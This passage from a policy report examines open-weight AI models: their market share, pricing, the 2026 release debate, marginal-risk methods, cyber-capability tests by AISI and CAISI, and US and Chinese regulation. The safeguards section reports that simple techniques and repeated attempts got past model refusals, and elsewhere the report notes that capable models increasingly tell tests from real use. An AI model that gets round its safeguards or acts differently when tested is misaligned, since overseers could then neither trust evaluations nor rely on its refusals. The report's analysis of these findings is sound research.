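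Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. In July, Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. These shares give an HHI of about 1,790, or at most about 2,020 with the smaller developers included, which is near the American threshold for high concentration. Measured by spending, Anthropic's 65.1% share alone contributes 4,238 points, far above that threshold.

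No gateway covers the whole market. OpenRouter's traffic may not be representative, although *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes them as a representative cross-section of use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of open-model use "incredibly imprecise" and says he has not seen the big cloud companies break down their figures by type of model. Fireworks, a host of open-weight models, reports serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers with customised models, while OpenRouter's total in late November was about 36 trillion a day. Both gateways also miss people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the developers' own apps.

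### The gap in capability

In Mozilla's comparison of leading models on 1 September 2026, the top four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, were closed. The next four were open-weight or due to become so. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. On another index, from Epoch AI, the gap was five points, compared with an average of eight, which corresponds to about four months of progress. OpenAI has since released more closed models, so the gap may have widened again.

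Mozilla also compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. This length has been doubling about every five and a half months for closed models, so open models lag by about 4.4 months. Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

Open models' four-month lag hardly matters to a company whose task last year's models could already do, but it matters a great deal if only the newest closed model can do the task. The company then has no open substitute until open models catch up, and by that time a better closed model may be available. Open models therefore compete less in the most expensive part of the market than in the rest. In coding, the largest use on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's models accounted for nearly a third of the tokens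 in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending.

Price per token can exaggerate how cheap an open model is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs 40% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol per input token and 50% less per output token. But Taboga notes that K3 generates about twice as many output tokens as a typical model on the same tests, so running the whole Artificial Analysis set cost only 29% less with K3 than with Sol. K3 was also less than half as fast.

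The gap between open and closed models might grow in some specialised fields, even if it stays small on general tests. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that training increasingly relies on data that isn't on the public web, for example in law and medicine, which makes closed models harder to keep up with.

### Do open models hold down the price of closed ones?

Open models could hold down the prices of closed models even if few buyers switched. Suppose a company would pay up to $20 for a closed model to do a task. An open model could do it for $2, but the company would pay $6 more for the closed model because it is better and saves trouble. The closed supplier can then charge at most $8, so the company saves up to $12 without switching.

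Nagle and Yue think open models probably restrain closed prices in this way, though they could not test it. They estimated that without open models, current users of those models would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year in total. The estimate assumes closed prices would stay the same, so it leaves out any benefit to users of closed models.

The short-term evidence for such restraint is weak. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July 2026, but Vercel calculated that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Anthropic's average price per token went from 3.4 times that of other developers in June to 4.4 times in July.

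Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price fell by another 23.2% in August. Vercel puts open-weight prices at about a seventh of what the leading closed developers charge. At that ratio, a rise in the open-weight share from 36% to 56% would lower the average price by about 25% even if no supplier changed its prices. In both months, then, customers seem to have saved money by switching to cheaper models rather than by paying less for the ones they already used.

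OpenRouter's average price fell much further, by 84% between January and November. *OpenRouter年度报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the gateway's data, attributes 28% of that decline to the move to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to cached input, which suppliers charge less for because the model has already processed it. New models with lower launch prices also contributed. Open weights might be holding down closed developers' prices here, because a closed developer may respond to a cheap rival by launching a new model rather than discounting an existing one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of the average price on Vercel's gateway. But OpenAI also has closed competitors with cheap models, so we can't tell how much of that low price is due to open weights.

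Open weights don't guarantee a low price. DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, and the model's permissive licence let any host charge less. Kimi K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens, and large companies that sell access to it need an agreement with Moonshot, so they can't compete as freely as DeepSeek's hosts.

### Who gains when the model is free?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that open release does not by itself make AI more democratic or competitive, and can strengthen the largest firms. People who download a model still need computing power, which a few companies own, and a way to reach customers. A company that releases a model or a programming tool can also benefit from outsiders' unpaid work on it.

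Taboga's paper supports part of this argument with later evidence. He compared share prices around the launches of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that were close to the best closed ones:

| Company | Around R1's launch | Around K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (models) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (models) | Not listed | −17.1% |
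| Alibaba (models, cloud and shopping) | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent (models, games and messaging) | +1.4% | −1.3% |

After K3's launch, Chinese companies that mainly sell models lost the most, while those with large businesses in other layers lost little. Taboga concludes that open weights move profits, rather than eliminating them, to the owners of computing capacity, distribution and customer relationships. He warns that other news affected prices on the same days, so the comparison can't prove this.

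Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Nvidia recovered from its fall in 2025, and its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. But Nvidia would also have sold more chips if all the growth had been in closed models. Its success is evidence that open weights have left the chip market concentrated, but only weak evidence that they have made it more concentrated.

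Cheap open models can lower a customer's model costs while making chip and cloud computing suppliers more important. The number of suppliers the customer can choose from determines whether it is less dependent overall.

### Economies of scale

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives an economic reason to expect concentration. Training a model costs a lot, but serving another customer costs little, so the supplier with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has to charge $6 per million to break even, while one that sells 1,000 trillion needs only $1.50. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply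 than several could, but they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

The second prediction has held up well. The number of hosts and other suppliers on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and several open-weight developers now compete at low prices. The first prediction has not come true so far. In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all had models near the top of the general tests, although Anthropic received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway. Demand may have grown fast enough to support several large developers, and a natural monopoly could still emerge if that growth slows.

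Training may also cost less than Vipra and Korinek feared, at least for developers that follow others. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million and the cost of a later stage at $294,000. Outside estimates are $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek's figure for the base model excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts have questioned the company's claims.

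### A small group of suppliers that can stop

A host that didn't train the model has no training costs to recover and can charge close to $1 in the example above, but someone still has to pay the $500 million. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate why developers release weights, and finds that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On this estimate, developers publish weights mainly because they expect to gain later, so they may stop if they come to expect less or if they grow strong enough to sell a closed model instead.

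A developer can quickly change its policy on releasing weights. Meta, which had made its name in AI with the downloadable Llama models, released Muse Spark without weights in April 2026, then returned to open releases. Companies that had planned products around Meta's next open model had no say in either decision.

If a leading open-weight developer stopped releasing models, few others could replace it. Seven Chinese companies accounted for 83% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to 凤凰网. They compete with one another, but a change in Chinese policy could affect all seven. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* adds that outsiders can't tell how far these companies depend on state support. It also suggests that, if claims of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) are true, open developers rely heavily on work that closed developers paid for. In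 February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. If open developers depend on distillation, closed developers could slow them by hiding more of their models' reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts.

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its developer stops releasing new ones, but commercial users soon move to newer models. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that had not been available there six months earlier. A company that had to keep using the same open model for two years would fall behind rivals that bought newer ones.

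### Why science may be different

Scientists depend much less on the newest models, and often adopt ones that are several years old. If every developer stopped publishing weights, a team that finds tumours with an old image classifier could carry on for years, unlike a software company that needs the best coding agent.

Small models also make it easier to avoid the concentrated layers of the market, because a laboratory that runs one locally does not pay a host or a data centre. A typical model in medicine runs on a desktop computer, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so almost everyone who uses it needs a host or a data centre.

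Scientists often need to modify or inspect a model, and many have the skills to do so. Taboga considers such users an important but small part of the commercial market, since most businesses want a finished product with support. But Fireworks reports that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, so some companies also value open weights because they can modify the model.

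Price probably matters less in a typical research project than in a large company. Suppose a psychologist has a model sort 10,000 survey answers of 300 tokens each. At the average prices that Nagle and Yue found, the job would cost $5.58 with a closed model and $0.69 with an open one. A company that uses a trillion tokens a year would pay $1.86 million for a closed model and $230,000 for an open one. The psychologist may choose an open model so that others can repeat the study. The company may choose one to save $1.63 million, and would go back to a closed model if that became cheaper.

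Scientific use brings AI developers little revenue. Nearly all the models in scientific papers could therefore be open-weight without noticeably changing OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's shares of market revenue.

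## Do the benefits of open release outweigh its risks?

For almost every model that scientists use, the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The serious dispute is about a few of the most capable models, which can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those models is still mixed, and nobody can take back weights once they are public.

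The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation.

### The industry's case for release

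On 24 July, a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Their argument has five premises:

1. When many organisations can run and adapt a model, they compete with each other, which lowers prices.
2. Customers who hold the weights control their own data and can't be locked in to one provider.
3. Outsiders who can examine a model find flaws and develop safeguards.
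4. A society that relies on a few closed models has a few single points of failure.
5. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities.

The companies conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should avoid "premature restrictions". They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But their conclusion depends on a sixth premise, that these benefits outweigh the harm from release, and they do not estimate that harm.

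The first premise has the best evidence, since many hosts compete to run the same open model at low prices, although most of the money still goes to closed developers. The second premise is true of customers with the hardware and skills to run a model, but they still have to retest their work when they replace the model.

The evidence for the third premise is weaker. Open weights let outsiders test a model but don't ensure that anyone does, and a user who finds a flaw can't repair the copies other people have downloaded.

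The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June supports the fourth premise, because one government order cut off every customer for more than two weeks. But open models can also be a single point of failure. If thousands of companies build on the same version of Qwen, a hidden flaw could affect all of them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare this danger to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put much of the world's computing at risk because so many machines used Intel or ARM processors. They expect customisation to reduce the danger by making the copies behave differently. The fifth premise is the most disputed.

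Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including chip makers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), cloud companies (Amazon and CoreWeave), hosts of open models (Together AI and Fireworks) and investors (Andreessen Horowitz). A free model increases demand for the chips and computing time needed to run it. The letter also defends distillation as a widely used technique, which benefits companies that rely on it.

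Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed later. Their support is more surprising because they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, though both also publish open ones.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement it published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

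Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Open release has little effect on this danger, because such a government could train its best model in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of this, because developers can't withdraw them and can't easily monitor them or maintain their safeguards. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

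He asks for three other measures:

| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling | Keep authoritarian governments from training the most powerful models |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | Stop developers from getting round the chip controls by copying stronger models |
| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Find dangerous capabilities before release |

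Amodei rejects the industry's third and fifth premises as general rules. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that an attacker with a capable model could act quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. Amodei admits a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. The measures Amodei does support would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors, particularly Chinese developers that lack chips. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, just as Nvidia's chip sales don't make the industry's argument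 wrong.

Mandatory testing could be harder on open models than on closed ones. Suppose a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous skill. The closed model's developer can add monitoring, block suspicious accounts and ask to have the model tested with those protections in place. The open model's developer can't rely on any of them, so its model might fail every time. A strict test would then effectively ban the most capable open models, even if the same rule applied to closed ones. Amodei does not specify which models count as sufficiently capable or what should happen to one that fails.

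The companies and Amodei disagree less than the public argument suggested. Neither wants a general ban, and both favour testing. The companies want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to look for dangers before anyone can download the model.

### Marginal risk

The danger of releasing an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Suppose criminals would defraud 1,000 people a year without a chatbot, 1,300 with a closed chatbot whose safeguards partly work, and 1,400 with an open model. The marginal risk of the open model is 400 victims a year compared with having no chatbot, but only 100 compared with the closed one.

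Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
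6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left the analysis incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and no one had shown that criminals had succeeded with an open model. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because people with little skill could use versions of open image models that others had fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone. Several of the authors worked at organisations that publish or promote open models, such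 as Meta and Hugging Face, but they did not conclude that open models were safe in general.

The paper's low estimate for cybersecurity rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions looked reasonable in February 2024. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human guidance, so the 2024 estimate is of little use for judging the newest models.

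Some developers now estimate marginal risk before release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other open and closed models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, because a malicious user can train the refusals away.

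Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, made a similar comparison for its model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes its own tests, a fine-tuning study and checks by four outside organisations. It concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

This comparison can miss a cumulative increase in harm when many developers use it in turn. Suppose each new open model enables 5% more harm than the last, and every developer considers that increase too small to matter. After ten releases, the harm enabled would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A comparison with a fixed date, or with a world without open models, would show the increase.

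*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release can't show how much harm will follow, since other people may fine-tune the model later. Testing has also become harder because the most capable models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use.

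### How far open models trail in cyber capability

The marginal risk of an open model is naturally measured against closed models, so it depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this gap by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

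AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could manage to work that needs a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

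The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a computer network. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model from seven months earlier. AISI trusts these results less because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the people and software that defend a well-protected company, so success in the simulation doesn't prove that a model could attack such a company.

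The open models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though attackers and defenders would benefit equally.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to Opus 4.6's, so the two governments' institutes agree on the short end of the range.

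But when the leading models improve quickly, a gap of months can mean a large difference in ability. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and records how far a model gets towards exploiting each. CAISI gives K3 a score of 32%, better than GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

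In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. Outside tests support a smaller claim. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but behind those of the leading models.

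### Safeguards and actual attacks

An open model that is no more capable than a closed one could still add to the risk if only the closed one had working safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and designed Claude's safeguards. However, AISI had already found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. When V4-Pro refused a task, a few more attempts usually got past the refusal.

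Some attackers can already misuse closed models, which lowers the marginal risk of open release. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model can detect a new method of attack, block it for all users and close the attacker's account.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest full edition of that report, reviews the scientific evidence at the request of governments. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote it with more than 100 other experts. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report finds that technical safeguards have improved but still have significant limitations, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

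On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The absence of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

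Later that month, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on the people who respond to such flaws seemed like "the system working". A wave of disclosures doesn't show that open models caused harm, since defenders may have found the flaws first, or used closed models to find them.

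### Why waiting can be worth more than releasing now

A developer can't withdraw an open model that proves harmful after release, so it may do better to wait for more evidence before releasing one, even when release looks beneficial on average.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is harmless and a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Over two years, releasing a harmless model would bring society $100 million in benefits, and releasing a dangerous one would do $300 million of net damage. Both build up evenly over time, so six months account for a quarter of each. The developer could also wait six months, by which time tests will have shown which kind of model it is:

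| Plan | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanently | +$100 million | −$300 million | +$20 million |
| Wait six months, then release only if harmless | +$75 million | $0 | +$60 million |
| Release now, with the power to recall it after six months | +$100 million | −$75 million | +$65 million |
| Wait six months, learn nothing and release anyway | +$75 million | −$225 million | +$15 million |

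Releasing now is worth $20 million on average, so a developer that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing should release. But waiting is worth three times as much, because the developer avoids the damage and loses only six months of benefits. The third row applies to a model behind an API, which its developer can withdraw, so releasing it immediately is slightly better than waiting.

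The last row shows that waiting is valuable only if something useful happens in the meantime. If the tests detected a dangerous model only half the time, waiting would still be worth $37.5 million. It would be worth the same if the developer learned nothing but defenders used the six months to halve the later damage.

This second benefit explains why AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If they repaired a flaw before similar open models appeared, those models could not exploit it on updated systems.

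Z.ai used a short delay of this kind for GLM-5.3, giving the model first to selected security partners and publishing the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Two weeks is enough to run many tests but probably not to fix many of the problems they reveal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with such strong hacking skills in a post on 17 August, less than a month after his company signed the letter in favour of open weights.

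Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access in stages. A developer might begin with a monitored API, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and give vetted defenders more access than other users. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported it. Outsiders may reasonably worry that a developer with a profitable API will never find the evidence sufficient.

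### What delay costs

In the example, the developer loses only a quarter of the benefits by waiting, but a real model may become outdated much faster. If waiting six months left less than $25 million of the original $100 million, immediate release would be better, because 80% of $25 million is the same $20 million. Businesses soon move to newer models, so a commercial model could lose much of its value during a long delay. A scientific model that people use for six years would lose less.

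Delay also hurts defenders. A small company or hospital that can't get into a vetted programme may depend on open models to check its own software, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people who secure systems. Whether wider access helps on balance depends on how quickly users can fix the flaws they find. A team that maintains one website can install a fix in an afternoon, while a manufacturer may need months to update old machines.

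Waiting has another drawback if only some countries do it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States gave up on open models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones with weaker protections. He wants American developers to produce open models with safeguards that users can't easily remove, and to share the methods with China. His argument would be strong if such safeguards existed, but Thinking Machines Lab calls the removal of dangerous capabilities "an active research question". Even if they did exist, a user who wanted a model without safeguards could choose a different one.

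If a competitor will soon release a similar model, holding one back prevents less harm, but releasing it also brings less benefit, since everyone who wanted the first model could download the second. For example, if a Chinese laboratory will publish an equally capable model in a month, an American release today adds a month of both extra use and extra misuse. People often cite a competitor's coming release as a reason not to hold a model back, but this argument favours release only if the American model is better in some lasting way, such as being safer.

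### Does use in science support releasing the strongest models?

The scientific benefits of open weights come mostly from models that nobody proposes to restrict. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, more than 4,000 times as many as the average model adopted in medicine. A small classifier that finds tumours can't help anyone attack a computer network, and a team that uses one gains nothing from the release of GLM-5.3.

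Each release therefore needs its own comparison of benefits and risks. A high share of open-weight models in scientific papers is a good reason not to restrict open models as a category, but a weak reason to publish a model that can plan a cyberattack. A rule for the most capable models need not affect the others. Amodei welcomes proposals that would fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing.

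The number of weights is only a rough guide to danger, however. The image models that people use to make fake sexual pictures can be small enough to run on a phone, so a rule based on size would miss them. A rule based on what a model can do is better, but it would cover more models every year as developers make smaller models more capable. If governments never adjusted the threshold, the rule could eventually cover models that an ordinary laboratory would want to run.

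Scientists also tend to adopt models several years after release, so some of today's most capable models might become useful in biology or engineering around 2030, once hardware is cheaper. A permanent restriction would therefore harm science more than current papers suggest, though a six-month delay would do very little harm.

Research on AI itself is the main exception. People who study a model's internal calculations need its weights, and Kapoor and colleagues also consider weights essential for several kinds of safety and security research. AISI warns about the risks of open models, but the work of one of its teams partly depends on such models. Some of the behaviour that matters most may appear only in strong models. For example, a researcher can't learn how a model distinguishes a test from real use by studying a small image classifier, which doesn't make that distinction.

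Developers could give vetted researchers the weights without publishing them, which would allow much of this work. But a developer that chooses who may study its model can exclude its critics, and other teams couldn't check the results without its permission. Safety filters can also prevent some research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated online behavior, including abuse, and needed a model that would produce toxic language.

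This is a good argument for having some strong open models, but researchers already have them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so researchers can study behaviour close to that of the leading models using weights that are already public. The research benefit of releasing a still more capable model is only what researchers could learn from it that they can't learn from existing ones, just as its marginal risk is only the harm it adds.

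## What are governments doing, and which policies would reduce dependence?

As of December 2026, the United States, China and the European Union do not appear to have general bans on open weights. The United States limits what some of its agencies may use, China has drafted a licensing system for exports of its strongest models, and the EU exempts many open models from part of its AI law. These measures mainly address security and safety. Policies such as public supercomputers and rules on moving data do more to reduce dependence on suppliers.

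### The United States

American officials have encouraged open weights at home while worrying about Chinese ones. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that a year later, after the release of Kimi K3, the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring origin labels. American gateways were still selling access to Chinese models in November, so no general ban was in force.

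Cheung and Wang found in August that the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. The closest it had come was a January 2025 Commerce Department rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the department dropped it two days before it was due to take effect.

The US government has more power over closed models than open ones because it can give orders to the company that runs a closed model. In June, it used an export control to take Claude Fable 5 offline. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen, lists the Commerce Department's withdrawal of that control. A ban on Chinese open models would be harder to enforce because thousands of copies are already on American computers. Officials would also have to decide whether a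 model that an American company built from Qwen counts as Chinese.

Limits on government purchases are easier to apply. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or the investment firm behind it. The Act also bars contractors from using it for defence work, though the department can grant exceptions, such as for some research. Several states, including Texas and New York, have barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. A university laboratory with no defence contract can still download DeepSeek's weights.

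Another purchasing rule, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor when they buy AI, for example through contract terms on moving data and models. It gives private customers no new rights.

The United States wants other countries to depend on American suppliers rather than Chinese ones. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a federal programme that helps groups of American companies sell bundled AI packages to foreign partners. A country that buys chips, cloud computing and models together may find it harder to replace any one of them later.

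### Why China supports open weights

Chinese officials want both open weights and control over them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called for open source and openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the same speech he asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government gives the two aims equal emphasis and has not yet decided how to balance them.

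Cheung and Wang trace much of the support for open weights to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing capacity, which put it two years behind. When a developer publishes its weights, programmers elsewhere improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Open weights also let Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces run a model offline, so no supplier can cut them off.

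Companies have their own reasons for releasing open weights, but their interests can change. A manager at Z.ai said the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Webster notes that Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

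Webster suggests that the Chinese government may not have stopped the release of the strongest models because officials see an advantage in following the Americans by about six months. If a new kind of model turns out to be dangerous, American companies will probably discover this first, which leaves China time to block its own releases. He also doubts that a stronger model would by itself make China much more vulnerable, because an attacker also needs skill and computing power.

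CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

Legal scholars had proposed stricter review for more capable models. At a May meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file a notice. Under this proposal, frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would generally not publish models that bear on national security.

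### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), which reproduces the official announcement, gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation. As of early December, the controls still appear to be a draft, but an interim rule took effect immediately, requiring companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

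The draft would extend MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), which bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list. It would add 14 technologies to the banned list, including AI that generates and alters malicious code, and 26 to the restricted list, including AI that helps to find software flaws. A successor to GLM-5.3 that also specialised in finding software flaws could therefore need an export licence.

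*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the catalogue would restrict a large model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. These reported thresholds come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would face restrictions at any size, and those trained on "core data" could not be exported. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size limit. GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion, but a model of that size could still be restricted if it ranked among the ten most capable.

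The top-ten test would apply to a model only until competitors' better models pushed it out of the top ten. Its developer could wait for that and then publish it freely, provided it met no other criterion. The ministry also promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

A restricted model would not need the same permission for every kind of use abroad. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation, which amounts to this:

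| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| API, website, app or light version on a device | No control |
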